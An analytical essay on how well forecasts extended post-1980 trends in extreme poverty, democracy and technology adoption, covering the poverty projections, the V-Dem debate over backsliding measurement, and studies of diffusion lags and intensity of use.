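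The low figure for China is questionable because the state rationed food and housing as well as fixing their prices, and a low official price is worth little to a family that can't buy more at that price. The paper defends the figure by noting that China also did well on other social indicators at the time. This is evidence that its people were better off than their incomes implied, but it is harder to believe that only about one in twenty lacked basic necessities.

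In a 2019 exchange with Hickel, Joe Hasell and Max Roser pointed out that the share of people in poverty has fallen wherever one draws the line. This answers the complaint that the World Bank's line is too low, but not the complaint about prices, since every dollar line uses the same PPPs. The Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (2026) defends the $3.00 line on the grounds that it tracks the people in greatest need and reflects how the poorest countries define poverty. That is a good reason to keep a low line, but it doesn't address the complaint about prices either.

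Allen's method measures deprivation more directly, but it needs detailed price data, which are scarce for poor countries in the 1980s. Both methods show that the poverty rate fell after 1980, but they give different rates of decline, and a forecaster needs that rate to extend the trend.

### How the forecasts of 2013 and 2014 turned out

In 2013, as the World Bank was adopting a goal of reducing extreme poverty to 3% of the world's people by 2030, several economists asked whether the existing trend would achieve it. Ravallion (2013) gave the simplest answer in *How Long Will It Take to Lift One Billion People*. The developing world's poverty rate, measured at $1.25 a day in 2005 prices, had fallen by about one percentage point a year since 1981, and would reach 3% in 2027 if that pace continued. Ravallion called this path optimistic. In his pessimistic path, the developing world outside China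 returned to its slower progress of the 1980s and 1990s, and lifting a billion people out of poverty would take 50 years or more.

Chandy and colleagues noted that the same trend would end extreme poverty by 2030, but argued that it wouldn't last. They projected each country separately, using forecasts of its consumption growth, and estimated that 9.9% of the developing world would be in extreme poverty in 2020 and 5.4% in 2030. They regarded forecasting poverty as "a fool's errand" and gave a range for 2030 of 1.4% to 15.2%.

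The World Bank paper *Is Extreme Poverty Going to End?* (Yoshida, Uematsu and Sobrado, 2014) projected that 8.6% of the world's population would live in extreme poverty in 2030 if each country kept growing at its 2002–2010 rate. That is nearly three times the World Bank's goal of 3%.

They also explained why the straight line was a less cautious forecast than it looked. When many people live just below the poverty line, a little growth lifts a lot of them above it. Fewer people then remain near the line, so the same growth lifts fewer out of poverty. To keep the poverty rate falling by one percentage point a year, with every country growing equally, household spending would have had to grow by 2.7% a year in 2010–12, 5.1% in 2022–24 and an impossible 47.9% in 2028–30.

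The Bank set its earlier lines of $1.25, $1.90 and $2.15 to buy roughly the same amount in poor countries, so these forecasts are best compared with poverty on a line of that value. Today's headline rate of 10% would be an unfair comparison because it uses the $3.00 line, which is higher in real terms. For 2024, the older surveys and prices, with the $2.15 line, put about 692 million people in extreme poverty, or 8.5% of the world. The newer data, with the line raised only for inflation, give 540 million, or 6.6%.

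The next table gives every figure as a share of the world's population. This lowers the figures for the developing world by about 13%, the difference between the two bases in Yoshida and colleagues' projection. The 2024 figure for Chandy and colleagues is a straight-line interpolation between their 2020 and 2030 figures.

| | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, one point a year | 5.7% | 0.5% |
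| Chandy and colleagues, country growth forecasts | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Yoshida and colleagues, each country's past growth | not given | 8.6% |
| Outcome, newer data | 6.6% | |
| Outcome, older data | 8.5% | |

By 2024 the straight-line extrapolation was one to three percentage points too low, a smaller error than the headline rate suggests. The error will soon be much larger, because the extrapolation falls almost to zero by 2030, while the share of people below the $3.00 poverty line is falling by less than 0.2 points a year. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects that both the poverty rate and the number of poor people will be higher in 2030 than today if economies grow as they did over the past decade.

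The projection from each country's past growth looks much better. If poverty on the old poverty line stays near its 2024 level, the projected 8.6% will be almost exactly right on the older data and about two points too high on the newer data. Chandy and colleagues' baseline has also done well so far. But the two measurements of 2024 differ by almost two points, more than the gap between that baseline and the straight line for that year, so we can't rank the methods very finely until 2030.

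On the $1.90 series, the extreme poverty rate fell by an average of 0.92 percentage points a year from 1981 to 2010. Extending that fall in a straight line from 2010 gives 9.6% for 2017, and the published figure was 9.3%. A backtest in 2017 would have shown that simple extrapolation had worked for seven years, and the world rate itself would have given no reason to expect it to fail.

### Why the world rate misled forecasters

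The figures for individual countries gave reason to expect a slower fall in poverty. When Yoshida and colleagues gave every country the same growth rate, they projected a world poverty rate of 2.1% for 2030. The projection rose to 2.8% when they allowed for faster population growth in poor countries, and to 8.5% when they also let each country grow at its own rate. Allowing for changes in inequality added only 0.1 percentage points. Almost all of the increase arose because the poorest countries had slower income growth and faster population growth.

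A made-up world of two countries shows how this works. Country A has 100 million people and country B has 50 million, and 60% of people in each are poor. The poverty rate falls by three percentage points a year in A, until it reaches zero, and by half a point a year in B. A's population grows by 0.5% a year and B's by 2.5%, which are about the rates Mahler reports for countries with extreme poverty below and above 10%.

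| Year | Poverty in A | Poverty in B | World poverty | Poor people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 90 million |
| 10 | 30% | 55% | 39% | 67 million |
| 20 | 0% | 50% | 21% | 41 million |
| 30 | 0% | 45% | 21% | 47 million |
| 40 | 0% | 40% | 21% | 54 million |

For 20 years the world poverty rate falls almost in a straight line, by nearly two percentage points a year. In year 30 it is 21%, whereas extending the line would predict about 2%. It stays at 21% although neither country has had a crisis or changed course. A has no poverty left to reduce. B's poverty rate is still falling, but its share of the world's population is growing. This composition effect keeps the world rate flat, and the number of poor people rises.

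If $s_j$ is country $j$'s share of world population, the change in the world rate has two parts:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \sum_j s_j \frac{dh_j}{dt} + \sum_j h_j \frac{ds_j}{dt}$$

The first sum is progress within countries and the second is the composition effect. After year 20, B's progress lowers the world rate by a little over 0.2 points a year, and B's growing share of the population raises it by about the same amount. The world rate alone doesn't show the size of either part.

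The real world followed a similar path, with more countries. Chandy and colleagues described a fall led first by China, then by India, then by sub-Saharan Africa. In some years China alone cut the world rate by more than a percentage point. India could still cut it by half to three-quarters of a point a year. They expected Africa never to contribute more than 0.3 points a year, because so many of its poor lived far below the line. According to World Bank figures, the number of poor people in China fell from about a billion in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and the fall in the world rate slowed soon after.

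The global fall in extreme poverty slowed partly because the most successful part of the world had few extremely poor people left. The earlier, rapid fall took place among people who have mostly left extreme poverty. The people who are still extremely poor live in places that have made much less progress. An average over the past 40 years hides this difference, which matters for forecasting how a new technology would affect the poor.

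### Whether countries themselves have slowed down

Composition doesn't explain everything, because some countries have also stopped improving. To measure this, economists need to compare progress in countries at very different stages, and the usual measures, percentage points and percent change, can conflict. Between 2014 and 2019, the share of Indians without any toilet fell from 33% to 20%, a fall of 13 percentage points, or about 40 percent. A fall from 4% to 2% in another country would be larger in percent terms, at 50 percent, but would amount to only 2 percentage points.

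Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues (2026), in *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*, a World Bank paper, solve this by measuring progress in time. For each indicator, they use the experience of all countries since 1950 to estimate a typical path from the worst results to the best. A country's speed over a five-year span is then:

$$\text{speed} = \frac{\text{years the change typically takes}}{\text{years the country took}}$$

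If cutting poverty from 20% to 15% typically takes ten years, a country that does it in five has a speed of two, and a country that takes twenty has a speed of a half. This comparison accounts for progress being naturally faster at some stages than at others. Averaging the speeds across countries in each period gives the pace of development for that period.

Mahler and Wadhwa (2026), in *Tracking Progress in Global Development*, applied the method to six indicators with data back to 1950: extreme poverty, life expectancy, years of schooling, women's political empowerment, electricity supply and the carbon intensity of the economy. The average pace of progress is now the slowest since 1950. They estimate that if it had not slowed in the past decade, 150 million fewer people would be extremely poor and life expectancy would be almost a year longer. The World Bank gets a larger number, 243 million,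 by assuming that the world poverty rate kept falling after 2013 at the same proportional rate as from 2000 to 2013. The two figures use different base periods, but the composition effect probably also explains part of the gap, since only the Bank assumes that the world rate could keep falling at the pace China and India had set.

At their current pace, 54 countries would need more than a century to reach the level at which countries typically become high-income. The World Bank's *Measuring development in years* divides them into very poor countries making little progress, such as Haiti and Yemen, and better-off countries that have stalled or gone backwards, such as Russia, Venezuela and Lebanon.

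The method has weaknesses. Few countries have been observed at both ends of the path, so the typical path for today's poorest countries is based partly on countries that never resembled them. Surveys were rare in the early decades, so the poverty figures for that period are mostly estimates from economic growth, which makes a 75-year record less reliable for poverty than for life expectancy. The latest five-year spans also include the Covid-19 pandemic. However, the slowdown appears in too many separate indicators for a fault in the poverty data to explain it.

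Mahler's projection of rising world poverty uses the same method, continuing each country's current path. The projected rate in 2050 is about 15%, which would add more than 600 million poor people. From 1980 to 2019, between 85% and 95% of the world's poor lived in countries where poverty had fallen over the previous decade, but now more than half live in countries where it has risen. Of the eight countries with about half of the world's poor, only India has cut poverty substantially in the past ten years, while poverty has risen in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan.

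The 15% is also an extrapolation and deserves some of the same suspicion as Ravallion's 3%. It avoids the composition error, but it assumes that the trend from a bad decade will continue for another 25 years, even though wars end and countries have changed course before. If every country matched South Korea's historical pace, the rate in 2050 would be 1.2%. Few countries have ever matched that pace, so 1.2% is closer to a lower limit than a forecast. Still, the gap between 1.2% and 15% suggests that past trends only loosely constrain forecasts for the next 25 years.

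The researchers also checked 20 indicators with shorter records. Progress is at its slowest on record for many of them, including child mortality, undernourishment, vaccination and cereal yields. It is speeding up for only three: enrolment in higher education, mobile phone subscriptions and internet use. The last two measure the spread of information technology, so over the past decade technology reached people faster while their health and incomes improved more slowly. Phones and the internet may still have helped, since poverty might have risen further without them.

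## The spread and retreat of democracy since 1980, from expert ratings

Health and incomes have improved more slowly over the past decade, but democracy has declined after rising for more than 20 years. Anyone who uses the years since 1980 as evidence of what new technology does for people therefore has to account for this reversal. The size of the decline depends on how researchers measure democracy and on whether they average over countries or over people.

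### How V-Dem, Freedom House and Polity measure democracy

The V-Dem Institute, based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Each expert answers narrow questions about a country and year by choosing from a list of described options, rather than rating how democratic the country is. On the question of whether an election was free and fair, a 0 means the official results had little to do with the will of the people, and a 4 means any faults were largely unintentional and had no significant consequences. Five to ten experts usually answer each question.

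Two experts can see the same election and give it different marks, so V-Dem doesn't simply average the answers. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who belong to the V-Dem project, describe its statistical model in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). In the standard form of such a model, the chance that expert $r$ answers $k$ or lower is:

$$P(y_r \le k) = \Phi(\tau_{rk} - \beta_r z)$$

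Here $z$ is the unknown true level in that country and year, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The thresholds $\tau_{rk}$ describe how strict the expert is, since a strict expert needs a higher $z$ before giving a 4. $\beta_r$ describes the expert's reliability, and the model gives less weight to experts whose answers disagree with everyone else's. The model estimates $z$, $\tau_{rk}$ and $\beta_r$ together and gives an uncertainty range for each score.

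V-Dem then combines the answers into five components, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the share of adults who can vote, whether voters choose the officials who govern, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Its electoral democracy index is half a product and half a weighted average of these components, $x_1$ to $x_5$:

$$\text{EDI} = \frac{1}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{5} x_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

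The product is low for countries that have the forms of democracy without the freedoms. If a country has universal suffrage and elected officials but scores 0.5 on each of the other three components, its product is only 0.125. V-Dem's main measure, the liberal democracy index, also covers whether courts and the legislature restrain the government and whether the law protects individuals and minorities.

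The same data sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its chief executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they aren't free or fair enough to give voters a real choice. An electoral democracy holds elections that meet that standard, and a liberal democracy also has effective checks on the executive and equal protection of civil liberties.

Freedom House, an American organisation, has scored political rights and civil liberties since 1972. Its analysts meet to agree on each country's scores, which determine whether the country is classed as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Polity, an academic dataset that covers 1800 to 2018, concentrates on the rules of government. Of the ten points on its democracy scale, four are for constraints on the chief executive, three for choosing that executive by open competition, and three for competitive political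 participation. A country can therefore count as democratic in Polity when most of its adults can't vote, which matters for any series that goes back to the nineteenth century.

### The average country and the average person

Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026) explains the two usual ways to compute a world level from V-Dem's scores. One counts every country equally, so the Seychelles count as much as India, and the other weights each country by population. The two averages peaked at different times and have fallen by very different amounts.

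| Liberal democracy index | Last at its 2025 level | Peak | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over countries | 1995 | 0.41 in 2012 | 0.37 |
| Weighted by population | 1978 | 0.39 in 2003 | 0.27 |

The average country was less democratic in 1980 and 1990 than it is today, but more democratic in 2000. The average person had about as much democracy in 1980 as today, and more in 1990, 2000 and 2012. The two averages also differ on the electoral index. An article on Big Think puts the average country at 0.51 in 2021 and the average person at 0.41.

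India accounts for much of the difference. Its score has fallen by 0.31 since 2008, and because it has about 18% of the world's people, this lowered the population-weighted average by roughly 0.055, nearly half of that average's total fall since 2003. The same decline lowered the unweighted average over 179 countries by less than 0.002. The United States' score has fallen by 0.22 since 2023, which lowered the population-weighted average by about 0.009 and the unweighted average by about 0.001.

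V-Dem prefers the population-weighted figure because democracy means rule by the people, so it matters how many people have it. That figure is the right choice for describing how people live, but it is poor for estimating a trend because a few governments can move it, much as China and India moved the world poverty rate. The country average is better evidence of what countries tend to do. It has fallen only 10% from its peak, though V-Dem has found the fall statistically significant since 2020.

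### V-Dem's count of regimes in 2025

At the end of 2025, V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. About 74% of the world's people, or 6 billion, lived in autocracies, compared with 50% in 2005. Liberal democracies held 7%.

The world had 36 democracies in 1975 and has more than twice as many now, but the share of people living in them has risen only from 21% to 26%. The 1975 share was itself unusually low because India was under emergency rule that year.

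Sorting countries into types also makes gradual changes look sudden. The French news site L'Echo du Mardi, using Our World in Data's figures from an earlier edition of V-Dem's data, reported that the share of people living in democracies fell from 50% in 2018 to 32% in 2019. The 18-point drop is about equal to India's share of the world's population. India's score had been falling for a decade, and in 2019 it crossed the line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, and the current edition dates the crossing to 2017.

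V-Dem is unsure how to classify many countries close to that line, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. This means V-Dem can't be confident that autocracies outnumber democracies. It can be much more confident that most people live in autocracies, because China, India and Pakistan are all well below the line.

V-Dem also counts the countries that are becoming more or less democratic. A country qualifies if its score on the electoral index moves in one direction by more than 0.01 a year, for a total of more than 0.1. In 2025, 44 countries with 41% of the world's people were in autocratization, a sustained decline in democracy, and 18 countries with 5% of the world's people were becoming more democratic. In 2005, 12 countries were in autocratization and 27 were becoming more democratic.

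The number of countries in democratic decline peaked at 50 in 2021 and has fallen since, but V-Dem advises against extrapolating that fall. Countries leave the list when their decline stops, and Russia and Türkiye left because they had become stable autocracies. The most recent counts also tend to be revised upward, because a slow decline qualifies only once it is large enough, and V-Dem then backdates its start.

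The United States is the most striking new case. According to the University of Gothenburg, its liberal democracy score fell by 24% in one year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st among 179 countries. Most of the decline was in checks on the presidency, civil rights and freedom of expression. V-Dem scores the quality of elections only in years with a national election, so those ratings did not change in 2025. The November 2026 midterms will count in the next edition, due in March 2027.

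### Have the experts become harsher?

Ratings can fall because democracy has declined or because raters have become stricter. Little and Meng, two American political scientists, argue in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that researchers had not ruled out the second explanation. V-Dem's model corrects for an expert who is always strict. It assumes that each expert's strictness stays the same over time, so if all of them become stricter together, the model will record a decline in democracy:

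$$\text{change in score} = \text{change in democracy} + \text{change in shared bias}$$

Such a shift is plausible because news coverage of democratic decline has grown greatly and the internet makes abuses easier to discover. Experts may therefore see more abuses even if governments behave no worse.

Little and Meng therefore looked for facts that require little judgment. They reasoned that if leaders were dismantling democracy around the world, those leaders should be losing fewer elections. But ruling parties have lost at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, 234 leaders reached their term limits. Sixty of them made a serious attempt to stay on and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over the period. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen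 since about 2008. A simple index of 12 such indicators was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

Knutsen and colleagues replied that this index misses the way democracies now decline. Elected leaders put pressure on broadcasters, courts and civic groups but seldom stuff ballot boxes, and they know which abuses outsiders can easily document. Formal rules can also mislead. Rafael Correa removed term limits in Ecuador to seek a third term, whereas Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey while centralising power. The index also has technical faults. It gives the absence of term limits the same weight as the absence of voting rights, and in 43% of cases a quarter or more of the indicators are missing.

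The V-Dem team also checked its data for signs that its experts had grown more pessimistic. General pessimism should lower scores nearly everywhere, but from 2012 to 2022 scores clearly declined in only 32 countries, clearly improved in 11, and did not clearly change in more than 100. Ratings of free expression fell most often, while ratings of vote buying and of the capacity of election authorities hardly fell. When experts could revise their earlier scores, fewer than 1.4% did so on any question, and those who did were not consistently more negative.

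These tests are evidence against a uniform bias, but weaker evidence against a selective one. An expert could become stricter about this year's censorship without changing the scores for 2005, and would pass the revision test. Stricter standards would also affect vague questions about free expression more than questions about vote buying, and the V-Dem team found that pattern. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a response to their critics, Little and Meng made the general point that none of the tests directly measures a bias that all experts come to share over time. They conceded that their own indicators cover only part of democracy, but still asked why leaders who have weakened people's rights are not staying in power longer.

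*A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025), by the Democratic Erosion Consortium, explains that subjective measures leave more room for bias, while objective ones may miss the kinds of erosion that are hard to measure. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024). They trained a machine-learning model to predict each expert index from 26 observable facts, such as vote shares and changes of government, using only years before 2000, when nobody was expecting a decline. They then used the model to predict the scores for later years from the facts alone. All scores in the table are averages over 167 countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

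| Index | Experts' peak | Experts' latest score | Predicted peak | Predicted for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, electoral | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 (2022) | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 (2022) | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 |
| Polity | 0.710 (2015) | 0.705 (2018) | 0.710 (2016) | 0.688 |

The predicted scores also fall, but they start falling later than the actual scores, and for V-Dem and Freedom House they fall much less. The gap between actual and predicted scores is largest for Freedom House. It opens around 2006, when Freedom House reworded questions and took on many more analysts, so these changes may explain part of the long decline in its scores.

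Like some other forecasts, this method can go wrong because it assumes that a twentieth-century relationship still holds, in this case the one between observable facts and democracy. If leaders have since learned to keep multiparty elections while making it harder for themselves to lose, the same facts now indicate less democracy, and the model will predict scores that are too high. Its predictions for Hungary, India and Turkey were all higher than V-Dem's ratings.

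The dispute was over data that ended between 2020 and 2022. V-Dem's later ratings are lower, and the decline now includes elections. Over the past ten years, election quality has clearly declined in 22 countries and improved in seven. These are still expert ratings, so they don't settle the argument over bias, and I would not put much trust in the exact size of the decline.

The exact size of the retreat matters less for forecasting than whether the earlier trend continued, and nobody in the dispute found that it had. Even on Little and Meng's index, the rapid gains of the 1990s had slowed by 2000.

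### Huntington's waves and reverse waves

Democracy had also spread and retreated before 1980. Huntington (1991), in *Democracy's Third Wave*, divided its history into waves, when many more countries became democratic than stopped being democratic, and reverse waves, when the opposite happened. The table gives his counts of democracies, along with shares from his book *The Third Wave* (1991). The shares leave out countries with fewer than a million people.

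| Turning point | Democracies | Share of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the first wave, 1920s | 29 | 45% |
| Trough, 1942 | 12 | 20% |
| Peak of the second wave, 1962 | 36 | 32% |
| Trough, mid-1970s | 30 | 25% |
| Third wave under way, 1990 | 59 | 45% |

The number of democracies doubled between the 1920s and 1990, but so did the number of countries, so the share of countries that were democracies stayed the same. A series that begins around 1980 starts just after a low point and covers most of the third wave of democratization, which makes the spread of democracy look steadier than it was.

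Huntington thought social scientists could not reliably predict whether a third reverse wave would come. Instead of extrapolating, he asked whether the causes of the third wave were still at work, and by 1990 he believed many of them had weakened. He also listed events that might set off a reversal, including a return to authoritarian rule in Russia, an authoritarian government in India, and the rise of a China that grew rich without becoming democratic. V-Dem now classes Russia and India as electoral autocracies and China as a closed autocracy. Huntington identified the right countries to watch, but his list can't be scored as a forecast because he attached no dates or probabilities to it.

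V-Dem calls the present decline the third wave of autocratization and considers it worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. The decline is much milder, however, when measured by the share of democracies lost. The first reverse wave eliminated 17 of 29 democracies, while the number of democracies on V-Dem's definition has fallen from 95 in 2016 to 87. Two completed reverse waves are too few to predict how long a third will last or how severe it will be.

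### The logistic curve that ran into the twenty-second century

In 2002, George Modelski and Gardner Perry extrapolated the spread of democracy by modeling it like the spread of a new technology through a market. Using Polity's data, they fitted a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to the share of the world's population living in democracies every ten years from 1840 to 2000. The curve passes 10% in 1885, 50% in 1999 and 90% in 2113, which implies that the ratio of people inside democracies to people outside them grows by nearly 2% a year.

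The fit looked excellent. The share had grown from 3.9% in 1840, when only the United States and the United Kingdom qualified, to 57.1% in 2000. Modelski wrote in *Problems of Democratization* (2007), "A trend of such power is not easily reversed, or aborted." He also noticed that the latest point was well above the curve and warned that a slowdown could well follow. He therefore advised governments to consolidate existing democracies and not try to export democracy by force.

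The next table compares the curve with measured shares. The 2024 figure uses the definition of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, as reported in the encyclopedia article *Democracy Index*.

| Year | Curve | Measured share | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4% | 3.9% | Polity |
| 2000 | 50% | 57.1% | Polity |
| 2005 | 53% | 50% | V-Dem |
| 2024 | 62% | 45% | Economist Intelligence Unit |
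| 2025 | 62% | 26% | V-Dem |

On V-Dem's definition, the share in 2025 is 36 percentage points below the curve and matches the curve's value for about 1945. Differences in definition can't explain a gap that large, because V-Dem's figure was within a few points of the curve in 2005, but they do affect its size. The Economist Intelligence Unit still counts India as a "flawed democracy". If V-Dem also counted India as a democracy, its share would rise to about 44%, and the curve would be too high by 18 points instead of 36.

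Modelski's warning was right about the direction, but the share could have returned to the curve just by staying at its 2000 level until about 2014, when the curve reaches 57.1%. The model did not allow for a large and lasting fall, so its users have to treat every retreat, including that of the 1930s, as temporary. A forecast in 2000 that the share would stay at 57% would have been more accurate than the curve.

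Measuring democracy by its share of the world's population added to the risk, because that share can jump by 18 percentage points when one country crosses the threshold for counting as a democracy. Modelski acknowledged that India played a large part in giving democracies a majority of the world's people, and that China's path would decide much of what came next. A smooth curve through 17 data points makes the process look more regular than it is.

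### Cincotta's forecasts from age structure

Some forecasters used differences between countries instead of a world trend. In 2007 Richard Cincotta, a political demographer, and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council set out to forecast where liberal democracy would rise and fall between 2010 and 2020. They relied on a statistical link between democracy and median age. Since the early 1970s, countries with a median age between about 26 and 40 had been the most likely to become and remain Free on Freedom House's scale. Countries with younger populations had often lost that status, unless they were very small.

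Cincotta and his colleague applied this pattern to United Nations population projections and chose three groups of countries. Cincotta scored the results himself in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy* (2021).

| Group | Forecast for 2010–2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Egypt | At least one becomes Free | Tunisia did, in 2014 |
| Ecuador, Colombia, Venezuela | At least one becomes Free | None did, and Venezuela fell to Not Free |
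| Benin, Ghana, Mali | All three lose Free status | Mali and Benin did, Ghana did not |

The forecast for North Africa was impressive because most regional experts dismissed it and none of the five countries had ever been rated Free. The South American forecast failed, although the experts had found it quite plausible. In West Africa, many analysts thought Mali's democracy was secure until junior officers overthrew it in 2012.

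The test covered only three groups, and the greatest success, Tunisia, did not last. Its president dismissed the government in July 2021, and V-Dem now classes the country as an electoral autocracy. The population projections also introduced error, since Egypt's birth rate fell less than the United Nations had expected.

Cincotta's method still had an advantage over the logistic curve, because it could identify particular countries where democracy was likely to fail, even while the world total was near its peak. He admits that he expected too much liberalisation overall and did not foresee the weaknesses that emerged during the decade in countries with older populations. Hungary, Serbia, Montenegro and Ukraine all lost their Free status. So did Mexico, Peru, Indonesia and India, which had recently left the youngest group and so, under his theory, should have become safer.

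## How information technology spread since 1980, from adoption records

The spread of information technology is the steadiest of the three trends since 1980, and the most tempting to extend. Hardly any countries have given up computers, phones or the internet once people had them, whereas many have gained democracy and then lost it. Forecasters also have a proper reference class for information technology, because economists have records of dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries.

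### Computers, phones and the internet by income group

In 1980 the personal computer was a few years old, mobile phones were rare and the internet as we know it did not exist. The share of Americans using the internet rose from 0.8% in 1990 to 9% in 1995, 43% in 2000 and 68% in 2005, according to *Internet users for the United States*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on FRED. Other high-income countries followed a similar path, with the fastest growth between about 1995 and 2007. The rest of the world started later. According to the World Bank, 16% of people worldwide used the internet two decades ago, and over 70% do now.

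The latest figures from the ITU, published in November 2026, show how much still depends on income.

| 2026 | World | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 76% | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | 84% | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 59% | 86% | 4% |
| Mobile data per subscription per month | not given | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

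Upper-middle-income countries are much closer to the rich ones, at least in phone ownership. *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* (Odendaal, 2026) reports that more than 90% of people in these upper-middle-income countries own a phone.

A year earlier, the ITU had put internet use in low-income countries at 23%. Most of the apparent jump to 32% probably comes from revised estimates, since the agency re-estimates past years whenever it gets new data, and its figure for high-income countries fell by a point. Growth rates are more reliable when the figures for both years come from the same edition.

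Economists often convert gaps like these into years. Internet use in the United States passed 32% in 1999, so low-income countries as a group are about 27 years behind. In 1994, Vietnam reached the number of personal computers per person that the United States had in 1980, a gap of 14 years. Such a gap can arise because a technology arrived late or because people adopted it slowly once it arrived, and these two causes have different implications for the next technology.

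### Separating a late start from light use

Older studies of diffusion measured the share of possible users who had adopted a technology. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches did this for hybrid corn in the American Midwest and found that its share of corn acreage followed an S-shaped curve in each state. But this measure doesn't reflect how much each adopter uses the technology, so a household that makes one phone call a week counts the same as an office with fifty busy lines.

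In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured amounts instead, such as the number of telephone lines or the kilowatt-hours of electricity a country used. Amounts usually don't follow a logistic curve, since there is no equivalent of 100% for electricity. Comin and Hobijn found that countries' curves for a given technology have much the same shape but are shifted sideways or down. In simplified form, if $y_t$ is the logarithm of the amount in use in year $t$ and $\tau$ is the year of invention:

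$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

$D$ is the adoption lag, the years between the technology's invention and its first use in the country. A longer lag shifts the curve to the right. $\beta_1$ sets the height of the curve. Economists adjust $\beta_1$ for income and general productivity to estimate the intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology once it has adopted it. The $\beta_2$ term allows for steady long-run growth, and the logarithm makes growth fast at first and then slower.

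Suppose someone invents a machine in 1900, and the number in use in each country is proportional to the years since it arrived there. One country adopts it in 1910 and another in 1930. A third also adopts it in 1910 but uses it half as intensively.

| Year | Adopts in 1910 | Adopts in 1930 | Adopts in 1910, half intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 1960 | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| 2000 | 90 | 70 | 45 |

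The late adopter has a third as many machines as the leader in 1940 and nearly four-fifths as many by 2000. The light user never has more than half as many as the leader. The effect of a late start therefore shrinks over time, while low intensity of use can keep a country behind indefinitely.

The example also shows how economists can estimate a lag when nobody recorded the first machine. In 1940 the late adopter's stock is growing by 10% a year and the other two countries' stocks by 3.3%. Rapid growth that soon slows suggests that the technology arrived recently, whereas a low curve with the same shape as the leader's suggests light use.

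The method works only if the data include the early, curved part of the path. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo applied it to 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Only 1,275 of their 2,233 country-technology pairs gave plausible and precise estimates. Even the plausibility test was lenient, accepting estimates that put a country's adoption of a technology up to ten years before its invention.

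A sideways shift comes from anything that delays a technology's arrival, such as the cost of adopting it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, suggest several things that could push a curve down. Interest groups may get the government to restrict a technology, firms may be unable to borrow to buy it, or it may need something the country lacks, as cars need roads. They don't try to determine which matters most.

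### Lags converged while intensity diverged

The studies agree closely on the average lag. Comin and Hobijn found 45 years for 15 technologies, Comin and Mestieri found 42 years for 25, and Fink and colleagues found 41 years for 31. Comin and Mestieri also estimated intensity at 47% of the Western level in non-Western countries, and Fink and colleagues estimated it at 53% of the advanced-economy level in developing economies.

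The 53% figure is probably too high because it averages all 1,275 combinations, including 347 for advanced economies, whose own average is 100% by construction. Excluding those lowers the figure to about 43%, close to the 44% that Fink and colleagues get when they estimate developing economies separately. "About half" is still a fair summary, though slightly high.

The averages don't show the large differences between technologies. The intensities in this table are averages over all the countries studied, with advanced economies set at 100%, so they too are somewhat higher than they would be for developing economies alone.

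| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag | Average intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Newer technologies reach countries much sooner, and the change has been greatest in poor countries. Comin and Mestieri called this convergence in lags. The trend lines that Fink and colleagues fitted imply these typical lags:

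| Year of invention | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 39 years | 94 years |
| 1900 | 23 years | 35 years |
| 1980 | 13 years | 13 years |

The gap in adoption lags between developing and advanced economies, once more than 50 years, had closed by about 1980. Extending the trend lines for both groups to an invention of 2020 gives a lag of 10 years in advanced economies and 8 in developing ones, so poor countries would get new technology first. Nothing in the record suggests that this happens. For inventions since 1990, lags have fallen faster in advanced economies, though that estimate uses only 12 observations.

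The gap in intensity, by contrast, widened. For technologies invented before 1990, the fitted intensity in developing economies falls from 52% of the advanced-economy level for a technology invented in 1820 to 33% for one invented in 1980. The fit is loose, because the year of invention explains only about 3% of the variation, but Comin and Mestieri found the same divergence with their own set of technologies.

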